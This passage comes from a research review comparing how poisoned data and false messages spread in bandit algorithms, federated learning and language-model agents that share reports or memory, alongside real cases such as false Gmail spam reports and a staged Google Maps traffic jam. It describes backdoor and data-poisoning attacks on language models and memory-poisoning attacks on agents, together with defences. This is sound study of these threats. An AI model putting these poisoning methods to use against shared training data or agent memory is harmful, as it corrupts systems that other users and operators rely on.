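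How far an attack spreads in this example depends on which products each shop can choose. The result is the same whether the shops send individual ratings or running totals.

### Changing only the message

None of these simulations keeps the algorithm, margins, budget and attack fixed while changing only what agents send. Shi's comparison of raw ratings with totals comes closest, but the margins probably changed too. Hu and colleagues compare different algorithms, and Vial and colleagues change the rule for choosing advisers or remove communication altogether.

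A controlled test would run the same program twice, with agents sending individual ratings in one run and totals in the other. If every message arrived and both runs used the same random numbers, the agents' choices should be identical. A second pair of runs could give the narrow margin to agents sharing individual ratings and the wide margin to agents sharing totals. If the margins explain Shi's result, the agents sharing totals would have the steeper curve.

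Recommendations are harder to test this way because an agent cannot compute an average from a product's name. The agents would need another way to use the recommendations, so the algorithm would have to change as well as the message.

Lost messages could make sharing raw ratings differ from sharing running totals. If each message had a 10 per cent chance of being lost and were never resent, agents sharing raw ratings would permanently miss about a tenth of one another's ratings, so their averages would differ slightly. Agents sharing running totals would recover the missing information from the next total that arrived. This difference alone would not multiply the damage from a fake rating by N. In a large team, the fake would enter about nine-tenths of the raw-rating averages and move each about one-ninth further than if no messages were lost, so its total effect would stay about the same.

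## Experiments in federated learning

Experiments in federated learning train real models, mostly on images and more recently on text. As with the bandit simulations, few of them change only what the clients send. A new kind of message often comes with a new defence, and it may also allow attacks that were impossible before. When comparing results, it helps to check whether the attacker controlled the same number of clients and had the same poisoned data and the same freedom to send false messages.

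### Poisoned data and false updates

Most federated systems use some version of federated averaging. Each client trains a copy of the shared model, and the server averages the resulting weights, usually giving more influence to clients with more data.

With the same number of clients, false updates can do at least as much harm as poisoned data because, as El-Mhamdi and colleagues note, an attacker can always compute the update that a poisoned data set would produce and send that. Farhadkhani and colleagues' theorem that poisoned data can do as much harm as false updates applies only if the attacker can supply unlimited data, which experiments don't allow.

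*Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens* (2018) compared poisoned data with false updates on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing, with ten clients. One client tried to make the shared model misclassify a particular picture. Adding 1,000 mislabeled copies of the picture to its data had no effect on how the shared model classified it, because averaging shrank the client's update to about a tenth. Sending false updates, multiplied to offset this shrinking, worked much better. The attacker had one client in both cases, but multiplying updates is an extra power, and a server that clips large updates would remove most of it.

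Other comparisons found much smaller differences. In *Detection and Prevention Against Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (2022), two clients were corrupt. Random wrong labels on 900 of 2,500 images lowered the shared model's accuracy by 1.4 percentage points, altered pixels by 0.9, and lazy poisoning, a type of false update, by 1.01. The experimenters adjusted the amount of poisoned data until the effect was large enough to study, so these figures don't show that the attacks are equally strong.

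*A Field Guide to Federated Optimization* (2021) suggests that poisoned data may be strictly weaker than false updates, though nobody fully understands the difference. *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems* (2020) points out that poisoning data requires no tampering with the software on the client's device, so an attacker may prefer it even if it is weaker.

### When the plain mean beats robust rules

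A defence against false updates can backfire when clients compute their updates honestly from bad data. Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks*, trained models on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs). One of ten clients had wrong labels. In the simpler attack, this client changed each label b to 9 − b, so that a 2 became a 7, and then followed the protocol. Every aggregation rule faced the same attack, so this comparison holds the attacker's budget fixed.

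When the clients had similar data, robust rules mostly did as well as the plain mean or slightly better. When each client had images of only one class, all the rules lost accuracy, but the plain mean did best, and it also generally did best with two or three poisoned clients.

Suppose each of ten clients has images of a different digit, and consider the weight that links the answer "seven" to a pixel that is bright only in sevens. Only the client with sevens has any evidence about this weight. If it sends a change of 0.9 and the other nine send 0, a trimmed mean that drops the highest and lowest values discards the 0.9, and the model learns nothing from it. The plain mean is 0.09, so the model learns slowly.

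The plain mean is safe here only because wrong labels cannot produce an arbitrarily large gradient. In the simplest model that Peng and colleagues study, the pixel values limit its size, whatever the label. Let ξ be the largest distance between an honest client's gradient and the honest average, and let A be the largest such distance for a poisoned client. If a fraction δ of the clients is poisoned, the plain mean leaves an error of order

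δ² × A²

where the error is the average squared size of the remaining gradient. No rule that can't identify the poisoned clients can guarantee an error below order δ² times the smaller of A² and ξ². When honest clients differ so much that ξ is about as large as A, the plain mean is therefore the best possible rule, up to constants. The trimmed mean's error then has an extra factor of 1/(1 − 2δ)², which is 1.6 for one poisoned client in ten and 6.3 for three. If honest clients are nearly identical, ξ is close to zero and robust rules have the advantage.

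The table gives accuracies for a small neural network on MNIST. LFighter is a defence that groups similar gradients and discards the smaller, denser group as probably poisoned.

| Clients' data | Labels flipped at the poisoned client | Plain mean | Trimmed mean | LFighter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar | none | 94.4 | 94.3 | 94.2 |
| Similar | all | 94.2 | 93.7 | 94.4 |
| Quite different | none | 94.1 | 91.3 | 91.7 |
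| Quite different | all | 83.3 | 80.5 | 94.5 |
| Extremely different | none | 94.6 | 80.1 | 86.8 |
| Extremely different | all | 85.1 | 72.6 | 81.6 |

In the last two rows, the attack lowers the plain mean's score by 9.5 points and the trimmed mean's by 7.5. The plain mean still scores higher under attack because it starts more than 14 points ahead. Its advantage therefore comes from keeping unusual honest data rather than from losing less under attack, which makes the paper's title a little misleading.

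The plain mean's advantage also has exceptions. Peng and colleagues tested six levels of difference between clients and six label-flipping rates, from 0% to 100%. The plain mean had the highest accuracy in 21 of the 36 combinations. It ranked first at every flipping rate when clients differed most, but only at 0% when they differed least. LFighter was 11 points more accurate than the mean when clients were quite different and every label was flipped.

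No rule could have fully restored accuracy in the runs with one class per client. Only the poisoned client had examples of its class, so identifying and excluding it would have left none to train on. If all ten classes are equally common in the test set, accuracy without them can't exceed about 90 per cent.

*Topology-Independent Robustness of the Weighted Mean under Label Poisoning Attacks* (2026) extends this work to networks without a server, where each client takes a weighted mean of the models it receives. Again, robust rules did not consistently do better than the mean. The paper also notes that an attacker can corrupt its data in far more damaging ways than mislabeling it. A single client can still move a plain mean anywhere if it can send false updates of unlimited size.

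### Sending predictions instead of weights

In federated distillation, clients never send their weights. They send predictions for a public set of unlabelled examples, and the system uses these predictions as labels for further training. Chang, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2019), in *Cronus*, introduced an early version designed to resist poisoning. It works as follows:

1. Each client trains its own model on its private data.
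2. It sends the server a probability for every possible label of every public example, such as 80 per cent cat, 15 per cent dog and 5 per cent ship.
3. The server combines the clients' predictions for each example and sends the result back.
4. Each client continues training on both its private data and the public examples, with the combined predictions as labels. Steps 2 to 4 then repeat.

The Cronus server combines the clients' predictions by finding the direction in which they differ most, removing the predictions furthest from the average in that direction, and averaging the rest. The method assumes that attackers must shift their predictions in the same direction to move the average.

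The next table compares accuracies under the strongest of several attacks. The tests had between 16 and 32 honest clients. They used a single attacker against federated averaging, and one fewer attacker than there were honest clients against Cronus and a median of the clients' weights.

| Data set | Client alone | Averaging, honest | Averaging, attacked | Median, attacked | Cronus, honest | Cronus, attacked |
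|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 87.5 | 95.9 | 0.9 | 14.5 | 91.1 | 89.8 |
| Digits (MNIST) | 92.8 | 96.7 | 9.6 | 91.5 | 95.2 | 93.7 |
| Shopping records (Purchase) | 76.3 | 93.3 | 1.1 | 12.5 | 89.6 | 88.0 |
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 66.8 | 88.4 | 11.3 | 15.1 | 80.1 | 78.0 |

Two of these numbers are doubtful. Guessing among ten digits should be right about 10 per cent of the time, not 0.9 per cent. The paper also gives the median on Purchase a robustness ratio of 0.75, which implies an accuracy of about 70 per cent, not 12.5 per cent. The results for Cronus are more consistent, with losses of 1.3 to 2.1 points, although one passage gives a loss of 4.8 points on CIFAR-10.

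Even under attack, clients using Cronus did better than clients training alone. When every client was honest, however, Cronus improved accuracy less than federated averaging did. On CIFAR-10, pooling all the private data on the server would have raised accuracy from the 66.8 per cent that clients reached alone to 90.2 per cent. Cronus achieved 57 per cent of that improvement, and federated averaging achieved 92 per cent. Across all four data sets, the range was 40 to 74 per cent for Cronus and 76 to 94 per cent for federated averaging.

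The attacker controls the same number of clients in the comparison with the median, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the message, because Cronus also uses a different rule for combining messages and lets clients keep their own models instead of overwriting them. Testing its filter on weights would be difficult because the computing time grows with the cube of the message's length, and a set of weights might contain a million numbers, compared with ten for a prediction.

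The filter's guarantee also requires fewer clients when messages are short. The required number is of order (d/ε) × log d, where d is the message length and ε is the fraction of attackers. With nearly half the clients malicious, this is about 47 clients for ten classes and 950 for 100 classes, ignoring constant factors. The house-number experiment had 63 clients, but the shopping-records experiment, with 100 classes, had only 31, so the guarantee does not cover Cronus's good performance there.

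### Why a false prediction has less reach

Roux, Zimmer and Pokutta (2024), in *On the Byzantine-Resilience of Distillation-Based Federated Learning*, studied a simpler system in which the server averages the clients' predictions, trains its own model on the public examples, and sends that model to the clients for more training on their private data.

The result by Blanchard and colleagues implies that in plain federated averaging, one client that knows the others' weights can replace the whole model. A client that sends predictions instead of weights cannot do this, because its probabilities must lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1.

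If 19 honest clients give the cat probabilities above and one malicious client gives ship 100 per cent, the average is 76 per cent cat and about 10 per cent ship. If nine of the 20 clients are malicious, the average is 44 per cent cat and 48 per cent ship, so the averaged prediction is wrong. Nine malicious clients can change the label only on examples where the honest clients favour cat over ship by less than 9/11, or about 82 percentage points.

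The liars also cannot set the server's weights directly. They can only change the labels from which the server learns. Roux and colleagues show that this changes the gradient for an example by at most

√2 × C × α

where α is the fraction of liars, and C depends on the model and the example but not on the predictions. Clipping the updates in federated averaging gives a similar limit, so predictions have a much smaller advantage over clipped updates than over unclipped ones.

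In a test on photographs from CINIC-10, federated averaging collapsed when a tenth of the clients sent random noise as weights. When clients shared predictions instead, accuracy fell only from 80.2 to 76.9 per cent with nine of 20 clients sending random labels. This is partly because the attack on weights was stronger, since noise in the weights can be arbitrarily large.

Random labels are also a weak attack. Because they are unrelated to the pictures, they mostly teach the server's model to give each wrong class a slightly higher probability, and the correct class still gets the highest. The model can more easily learn false labels that depend on the picture, as when malicious clients label every ship a dog.

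Roux and colleagues designed two attacks that produce such patterns. In the first, malicious clients choose the class that honest clients consider least likely. In the second, they choose the class least similar to the one honest clients consider most likely. Both attacks assume that the malicious clients see the honest predictions before choosing. The second also used a separately trained model to measure similarity, which Roux and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic.

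The table gives accuracy on CINIC-10 when nine of the 20 clients are liars. Without liars, accuracy was 80.2 per cent. The geometric median is the prediction with the smallest total distance to all the clients' predictions.

| How the server combines predictions | Random class | Least likely class | Least similar class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 76.9 | 54.6 | 45.9 |
| Geometric median | 79.3 | 75.0 | 71.2 |
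| Cronus filter | 76.6 | 71.1 | 65.9 |
| ExpGuard | 78.8 | 77.4 | 79.2 |

The Cronus filter lost over 14 points under the strongest attack here, compared with about two in the original tests. In those tests, Chang and colleagues tried wrong labels and several attacks designed for weights, but none designed for predictions. The systems also differ in other ways, so the two losses aren't strictly comparable.

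ExpGuard, the new defence, scores each client on all the public examples together and carries the effect of the scores over from round to round. In every round, the server scores each client by how far its predictions lie from the others' and multiplies the client's influence by e^(−score). If dishonest clients score 2 and honest clients score 1 in every round, a dishonest client has about 1/150 of an honest client's influence after five rounds.

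Attackers can respond by having every malicious client copy, for each picture, whichever honest prediction would do the most harm. These copies don't stand out, since an honest client made the same prediction. Under this attack, accuracy with ExpGuard fell to about 73 per cent on CINIC-10. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, it fell from 66.8 per cent without malicious clients to between 46 and 50 per cent. The plain mean did slightly better than ExpGuard against this attack.

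A server that uses information from earlier rounds can also carry errors forward. When Roux and colleagues combined ExpGuard with the Cronus filter, accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the least-similar attack was 2.3 per cent, compared with 74.5 per cent with the filter alone. Perhaps the honest clients lost influence early and couldn't regain it. But the table reporting this result repeats several CINIC-10 figures in its CIFAR-10 columns, so it may contain mistakes.

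In all these tests, the clients had similar private data. Given the results of Peng and colleagues, ExpGuard might do worse when clients' data differ widely, because honest predictions could then look like attacks.

A fairer comparison between sharing weights and sharing predictions seems possible. Roux and colleagues point out that a liar in federated averaging could train on the same false labels and send the resulting update, though they leave this test for later work. Both systems would then have the same number of liars using the same false labels, so any remaining difference would come from what the clients share.

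### The same poison in one data set or many

The most direct test of a sharing rule would train a model twice on the same poisoned examples, once with all the data in one place and once with the data divided among clients. For a single step of training, arithmetic already gives the answer. If client i has nᵢ of the n examples and sends its average gradient gᵢ, the server computes

Σ (nᵢ/n) × gᵢ = (sum of the gradients of all n examples) / n

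This is exactly the gradient it would have computed from the pooled data. A poisoned example has the same effect under either rule, as with counts and sums in the bandit.

Whether the poison's influence equals its share of the pooled data depends on how the server weights clients. Suppose nine clients have 1,000 honest examples each and a tenth has 100 poisoned ones. The poisoned examples make up 1.1 per cent of the pool, but if the server gives every client equal weight, they have 10 per cent of the influence.

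The equality also fails when clients take several training steps before reporting, because their models drift apart. In experiments by Chang and colleagues with honest data, federated averaging finished only 0.5 to 1.8 points below central training in accuracy. They trained the central model only on honest data, so the experiments don't show how much drift changes the effect of poison.

*ProtegoFed* (2026) compares central and federated training on poisoned text, with a defence in place. The task is instruction tuning, in which a language model learns from examples of requests and answers. A filter called GraCeFul, designed for central training, caught a much smaller share of the poisoned examples in the federated case, so the attack succeeded more often. The filter did worse the less data each client had.

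Suppose 500 of 10,000 training examples contain the same hidden pattern. If all the data is in one place, those 500 form a large group that a filter can find. If the data is split evenly among 50 clients, each client has only 10 of them among its 200 examples, and they are harder to distinguish from a few odd but honest ones. This comparison therefore measures how much protection the defender loses when no one can see all the data. It doesn't show that a poisoned example does more harm to a federated model when there is no filter.

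*A Survey on Federated Learning Poisoning Attacks and Defenses* (2023) argues that federated learning is at greater risk than central training because participants can't see one another's data or training. In *Data Quality in Edge Machine Learning*, also a survey, Belgoumri, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2024) argue that faults are easier to detect when a data set is open to the whole network. Both arguments favour sharing raw data, at least for security, whereas Shi's theorem would suggest the opposite.

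*Poisoning Semi-supervised Federated Learning via Unlabeled Data* (2020) holds the budget fixed in another way, by comparing one client that has all the poisoned data with several clients that split the same amount. This isolates the effect of how the poisoned data is distributed, but not the effect of the type of message clients share.

### Language models, and whether the number or the fraction matters

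Recent experiments on language models mostly study backdoors. A backdoor is a hidden rule that makes a model misbehave only when its input contains a trigger, such as an unusual phrase.

*Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective* (2026) considers honest clients that have unknowingly collected some poisoned text, for example from a crowd-sourced data set. When less than 10 per cent of the training data was poisoned and the poisoned examples were spread over the clients, the attack succeeded more than 85 per cent of the time, and the model performed almost as well as before on ordinary tasks. Defences that look for malicious clients did not help. This is consistent with the earlier calculation, in which medians and trimmed means were weakest when fake data was spread thinly over all the learners.

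Another attack, which placed the poison at a few malicious clients, was much less successful. In *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025), the attacker tries to make the model refuse requests about chosen topics. When 10 per cent of the clients were malicious, the model refused fewer than 10 per cent of these requests. Sending false updates worked only slightly better than poisoning the data. Differences other than placement may explain part of the gap between 10 and 85 per cent, because the two attacks have different aims and the clients in the second also trained their models to be safe.

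Some experiments combine data poisoning with manipulated updates. In *FedGraph* (2026), up to four of ten clients poison half their data and also send manipulated updates. If all clients have equal amounts of data, up to 20 per cent of the total is poisoned. Because the attacks are combined, the result can't show how much of the harm comes from the data and how much from the updates.

These experiments describe the attacker by a percentage, which may be the wrong measure for ordinary training of language models. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The number of poisoned documents needed for a backdoor stayed nearly the same across this range of data sizes. They found the same pattern when they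 fine-tuned models that had already been trained.

This may be because honest text rarely contains the trigger, so adding more of it does little to correct the hidden rule. With false product ratings, by contrast, every honest rating of the same product counts against them.

Whether the finding carries over to federated learning could depend on how the system grows. In ordinary training, more data usually means more steps, and the influence of a poisoned document on its own step stays about the same. A federated server that selects ten clients per round and adds rounds as clients join would be similar. If the server instead averages all the clients in every round, going from ten clients to 1,000 cuts the influence of one poisoned client from a tenth to a thousandth, and the fraction of clients that are poisoned may matter.

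Souly and colleagues did not train federated models, and experiments with a fixed number of clients can't separate the effect of the number of poisoned examples from the effect of their fraction. *Federated Art Chase* (2026) tests image models with 0, 1, 3, 5 or 10 of 10 clients poisoned, so the number and the fraction rise together. Each level also uses a different random choice of clients. A test for language models would keep the same poisoned examples at one client and add honest clients, once with more clients per round and once with more rounds.

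## Experiments with language-model agents that share reports or memory

In federated learning, poisoned data change a model's weights, but agents built on language models usually keep their weights fixed while they work. Each agent is a program that gives the model text, such as the current task, messages from other agents and notes on earlier tasks, and then carries out the action the model outputs. The agent learns only in the sense that earlier reports and stored records affect its later actions, so deleting this text erases what it has learned.

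What an agent stores in memory can greatly affect its accuracy. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) gave an agent 100 solved questions about medical records and then nearly 2,400 new ones. When a new question closely resembled a stored one, the agent tended to repeat the stored solution, even if it was wrong. The agent answered 17 per cent correctly with only the original examples and 39 per cent when it also stored its own correct solutions. When it stored every solution, its own mistakes lowered its accuracy to 13 per cent, without any adversary. For an agent that detects network intrusions, the same choice of what to store changed accuracy by only about three percentage points.

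### A game with reversed reports

Liu, Dalton and colleagues (2026), in *Be Careful Who You Trust*, corrupted the reports that agents send one another in the Stag Hunt game. In each round, every player hunts either stag or hare. Hunting hare always earns 2 points. Hunting stag earns 4 if enough players choose it, and nothing otherwise. The main setting has five agents, and at least three must choose stag to earn the 4 points. They take turns, and each reads all the earlier reports before submitting a choice, a confidence level and a one-sentence reason. All the agents in a game use the same model. The experiment tested seven models, including GPT-5.2, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Llama-3.1-8B.

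The program randomly picks one to four of the five agents to be corrupted for the whole game. After a corrupted agent chooses, the program reverses the choice in the public record and has the same model write a plausible reason for the reversed choice. The other agents don't know about this, and the reversed choice also counts in the hunt.

The hunt succeeded in 97 per cent of rounds with one corrupted agent, but in only 12 per cent with four. In the four-agent case, the agents' original choices would have led to success in 78 per cent of rounds, so reversing the corrupted agents' choices accounts for most of the fall. If all five agents choose stag, the hunt still succeeds after two reversals but fails after three, whatever the agents believe. With four corrupted agents, it can succeed only if at least two of them originally chose hare.

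Liu, Dalton and colleagues warn that success before the reversal is not a clean baseline, because the agents had already read reversed reports when they made those choices. The experiment also had no five-agent games without corruption. The 78 per cent therefore doesn't show how well an honest group would have done, and the drop from 97 to 78 per cent doesn't measure the whole effect of the false reports.

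The reversal also changes both what the other agents read and which actions count. In the shop example, the shop would announce the wrong product and also recommend it to its customers. To isolate the effect of the false reports, the program would have to reverse the public record but carry out the original choices. Liu, Dalton and colleagues leave this for later work.

There is some evidence that the reports influenced choices. An honest agent was about 50 percentage points more likely to choose stag when all the earlier public reports named stag than when none did. This is only a correlation, since the agents in a game share the same history, which could have affected both the reports and the choices.

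With three or four corrupted agents, the honest agents would have done better to ignore the group and hunt hare, which guaranteed 2 points per turn. They averaged 1.70 points per turn with three corrupted agents and 1.44 with four. If the program had carried out the same original choices faithfully, the honest agents would have averaged 3.22 and 3.03.

In another test with three of the models, the program replaced corrupted agents' choices with random ones instead of reversing them. Success in the first round was 82 per cent with random choices, up from 61 per cent with reversed ones. A random replacement leaves a stag choice unchanged half the time, so this increase too may be mostly mechanical. The difference had disappeared by the third round, which only the longer games reached.

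### Voting with and without discussion

In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026) corrupted what agents read but not their messages or actions. Three agents answered a question, and one, two or all three received a false passage about it. They either discussed the question for three turns and then voted, or answered independently and the majority decided. The independent vote resembles recommendation-only sharing in the ten-shop example, where each shop judges the products on its own ratings.

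When one agent had read the false passage, discussion was never significantly better than the independent vote. On questions of moral judgement, it was 7 to 12 percentage points worse for all three models tested. In an independent vote, the other agents outvote the misinformed one, but in a discussion it can persuade them. Agents that disagreed with it switched to its answer in 24 to 62 per cent of cases when it spoke last in each turn, and in at most 17 per cent when it spoke first.

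The result reversed when two or three agents had read the passage. Discussion then scored up to 24 points higher than the independent vote, though one of the models improved on only some of the tasks. Bandit agents that all have the same false ratings have nothing to correct them with, but language models also have knowledge from training, which discussion presumably helped them use. Even with discussion, three agents that had all read the passage scored 16 to 45 points below a single agent that had not read it.

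A one-sentence warning that the passage might be unreliable raised accuracy by up to 18 points when all three agents had read the passage. When only one agent had read it, the warning helped in only some of the tests. The warning did no measurable harm when the passage was true. Adding a fourth agent to list unsupported claims before the vote didn't help. These tests used only passages that two of the three tested models had judged misleading. On two of the three tasks, the remaining passages reduced a single agent's accuracy only a seventh to a third as much as these did.

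### Full records and summaries

The experiment in *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to comparing sharing rules. It simulated 200 pairs of online discussions. The first agent to reply is hostile in one discussion of each pair and constructive in the other. All later agents have the same neutral instructions. A classifier scores the toxicity of each message from 0 to 1, and the table gives the average increase in toxicity among the later agents caused by the hostile reply.

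| What later agents read | Increase in toxicity |
|---|---|
| The full transcript | 0.268 |
| Only the message they are answering | 0.166 |
| That message and a running summary | 0.168 |
| Only a running summary | 0.012 |

Hostility spread about 22 times as much through the full transcript as through a summary alone. Agents that read the transcript see the insults themselves and tend to match their tone, whereas a summary leaves most of them out. The result is consistent with Shi's claim that sharing raw observations is more dangerous, but Shi's reason is different. A summary might preserve a false fact much more faithfully than it preserves insults, but the experiment did not test this.

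Some influence passed through the summaries, although the classifier rated all of them safe. Another measure, the toxicity of the next message after a safe-looking summary, increased by 0.097 for agents that read only the summary. It is unclear why this increase is eight times the figure in the table, since both measures should cover mostly the same messages.

The timing of the defence mattered more than its form. For agents that read both a message and a summary, the increase on this other measure was 0.140. Rewriting finished summaries reduced it to 0.086, and cleaning each message before the model summarized it reduced it to below 0.001. Similarly, a server that adds up ratings can cap each rating beforehand but cannot find the fake ones in the total.

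Kwon (2026), in *Manufactured Confidence*, studied how summaries change facts by testing mem0 and LangMem, two memory products that use a language model to turn conversations into stored facts. In every test, both products turned a tentative remark about a user's promotion into a definite statement of that user's access rights, while a store that kept the original words never did.

The wording had a large effect on five models that used such memories to decide whether to grant access. When the memory stated the false claim as a fact, the models wrongly granted 81 per cent of requests. When it said that the claim was probably true, they granted 0 to 40 per cent, depending on the model. Naming a user as the source of the definite claim substantially changed the results for only one of the five.

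A summary sentence that has lost both its source and the word "probably" doesn't show the reader how much evidence is behind it, whereas the count that shops send with their sum does.

Labelling memories as unverified helped only partly. With the label, the models still wrongly granted about 37 per cent of requests on average when they used the two products, compared with 17 per cent when the store kept the original words. One model did worse with the original words. In another test, three of the models also had access to a correct staff directory, and they made no wrong decisions. The directory plays the same role as verified ratings in a bandit, and the test assumes it is reliable. All these percentages come from small, constructed scenarios, so they are a poor guide to how often such errors occur in practice.

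Fact extraction may also remove some poison. *MemoryDojo* (2026) tested five memory systems and found that poisoned entries affected later tasks in all of them. Attempts to insert an entry succeeded less often in mem0 (61 per cent) than in the other systems, possibly because mem0's summaries left out some of the content.

Other experiments suggest that agents often ignore summaries. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, altered the stored experience of four systems, one of which lets several agents share a memory. Replacing full records of past tasks with irrelevant ones greatly reduced success on most tasks. Corrupting summaries or replacing them with meaningless characters usually made little difference. A false summary would do little harm to an agent that ignores it.

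These results probably differ from Kwon's because the tasks were different. In Kwon's main tests, the memory was the only evidence about a user's rights, while many of the agents Zhao and colleagues studied could look at the web page or room they were working in. The alterations were also random or irrelevant, and an adversary would choose more persuasive ones.

### Errors that survive deletion

BARBAR and similar bandit algorithms can recover from fake ratings because old fakes do not make new ratings false. Agents that store their own conclusions are not guaranteed to recover, because an old error can cause new ones. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes how a mistaken rule can lead an agent to act wrongly and then derive the same rule from the record of its actions. Deleting the original rule does not remove those records, so the agent can derive it again.

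The experiments compared four kinds of memory, using three models and three sets of tasks, without an adversary. The averages below give equal weight to all nine combinations of model and task set.

| What the agent keeps | Average success, per cent |
|---|---|
| Full records | 53.5 |
| Rules derived from the records | 49.0 |
| Both | 49.3 |
| Full records, with temporary advice for each task | 59.9 |

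In the last row, the agent writes advice from the records when it will help with a task, then discards it. These results support keeping the original records, though they don't show how much of the difference comes from repeated errors. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) found a similar pattern when agents passed knowledge along a chain. Most of the loss came from summarizing earlier summaries and disappeared when each agent summarized the original record instead.

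### How far the bandit analogy holds

The bandit calculations require knowing how much weight each report has. In the Stag Hunt, a simple rule weights earlier reports equally and uses the share that name stag as the chance that each other agent will choose it. With five agents and a threshold of three, the rule predicts stag if this share is at least about 39 per cent. Across all the settings, it correctly predicted 83 per cent of honest agents' choices, but only 62 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B. Equal weighting is therefore a reasonable approximation for most of these models when reports are simple. This result does not measure the effects of wording and speaking order in the other experiments.

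The arithmetic of voting still applies to language-model agents if an ordinary program counts their independent answers. When two of three answers are correct and agree, one false answer cannot change the result. The danger of relying on a single source also remains, as in the team of shops that all rely on one tester. *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems* (2026) tested a chain of four agents in which only the first received contaminated material. Without a defence, the contamination reached the final output in 75 per cent of 100 runs and affected all four agents in 39 per cent.

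Double counting, which can occur when shops forward ratings, also occurred in a memory system described in *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (2026). The system records how many experiences support each lesson. An early version counted an experience twice if the model listed it twice while merging lessons, and another version lost the support counts altogether. The developers now compare total support before and after each merge. The same check would be sensible for shops that combine their totals.

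The equivalence between raw ratings and totals does not apply to language-model agents, because a model's summary may omit a false statement, repeat it or make it more convincing. Sharing summaries could therefore be safer or more dangerous than sharing full records, depending on the content and the task.

More sharing can be harmful even when everyone is honest. Ilami and Heydari (2026), in *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, varied which of ten agents could see one another's past actions. In a bandit-like game, where one agent's discoveries helped the others, more observation tended to raise the group's payoff. In a game where agents could benefit from a common fund without contributing, the group did best when agents saw none of one another's actions. In the bandit model, one shop's choice never reduces another shop's reward, so this problem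 does not arise. Ilami and Heydari's experiment used a single small model.

None of these studies defines a budget comparable to Γ, and there is no agreed way to measure how much a sentence changes when "may" becomes "is". *MemForm* (2026) comes closest, because it compares clean and poisoned memories with the same number of records, but it does not control how much each record changes. Harm also may not add up from record to record, since *MemPoison* (2026) describes cases in which several records look plausible separately but mislead an agent that reads them together.

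Shi's factor of N is therefore impossible to test exactly in these systems. Experimenters could test it partially by inserting the same false record into a shared memory and varying only the number of agents that can read it, while keeping the number of honest records per agent constant. They would also have to control indirect routes, because an entry that one agent writes can move into shared memory and reach another agent later, even if the two never exchange a message (*MAPLE-Guard*, 2026).

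## Observations of shared-data systems in use

In an experiment, the researcher decides how much data the attacker can corrupt, but someone attacking a working service has to obtain accounts, phones or access to software, and risks discovery. Documented attacks therefore give some idea of how much data an attacker could realistically corrupt.

### False reports to Gmail and the app stores

Google uses Gmail users' reports of what is and isn't spam to train a filter that serves everybody. According to *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018), some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly exploit this by reporting huge numbers of spam messages as not spam. Google saw at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. Bursztein, a Google researcher, doesn't give the number of false reports, explain how Google recognised them or say whether the filter got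 worse.

Bursztein's first recommended defence is to limit how much training data can come from any small group of users. Suppose a million honest users report one message each, and 1,000 spam accounts report 1,000 each. Half of the two million reports are then false. If the filter uses at most ten reports per account, the false share drops to about 1 per cent, and the spammers need 100,000 accounts to get back to half. The cap works only because each report is linked to an account. The cap also gives spammers a reason to buy more accounts, and Bursztein blames such limits for much of the black market in accounts and internet addresses.

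He also recommends running each new filter alongside the old one on the same mail to see how much the results differ, and testing the new filter on a "golden" set of messages whose correct labels are known. The golden set resembles the verified ratings in a bandit, but Google uses it only to decide whether to release the filter, not to replace the poisoned reports.

App stores combine star ratings from their users. In 2017, members of the online forum 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings for CNN's app in the Google and Apple stores to push down its ranking. Bursztein, who describes the campaign, doesn't say how far the ranking fell. The effect of such a campaign depends on how many honest ratings an app has. In a plain average, 5,000 one-star ratings would lower the score of an app with 10,000 ratings from 4.0 to 3.0, but would lower the score of one with 100,000 ratings only to about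 3.9.

### Ninety-nine phones on one street

Google's *How navigation data makes Maps better for everyone* explains that Google Maps estimates traffic partly from the phones of people using it to navigate. For *Google Maps Hacks* (2020), the artist Simon Weckert pulled 99 second-hand smartphones through Berlin in a handcart, and the map showed a traffic jam on an empty street. Weckert disclosed the manipulation himself by publishing a video of it.

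According to Android Authority's *A guy carted 99 phones around to create traffic jams* (2020), each of Weckert's phones had its own SIM card and was navigating with Maps, and Maps showed no jam if the cart stood still. Android Authority interviewed Weckert and reported that he also used 99 different Google accounts. He therefore stayed within the kind of per-account limit that Bursztein recommends, but he needed 99 phones and SIM cards to do so.

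Technology Decisions' *Little red wagon causes 'traffic jam' on Google Maps* reports that the false jam disappeared when another vehicle using Maps drove past. A plain average or a median of the speeds would still have shown a jam. If 99 phones move at 5 km/h and one car at 50 km/h, the average is about 5.5 km/h and the median is 5 km/h. Perhaps Google treats one fast vehicle as evidence that the road is clear, which would give a single honest driver more influence than all of Weckert's phones.

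Phones of drivers who pass through a falsely reported jam could correct the mistake, but Google Maps would send those drivers around it, as 9to5Google points out. A shop has the same problem if fake ratings make it stop recommending a good product, because fewer customers may then buy the product and leave accurate ratings.

Weckert's phones were a negligible share of all the phones that use Maps, but presumably nearly all of those on that street. An attacker with one narrow target needs to supply a large share of only the data about that target.

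### Federated learning on millions of phones

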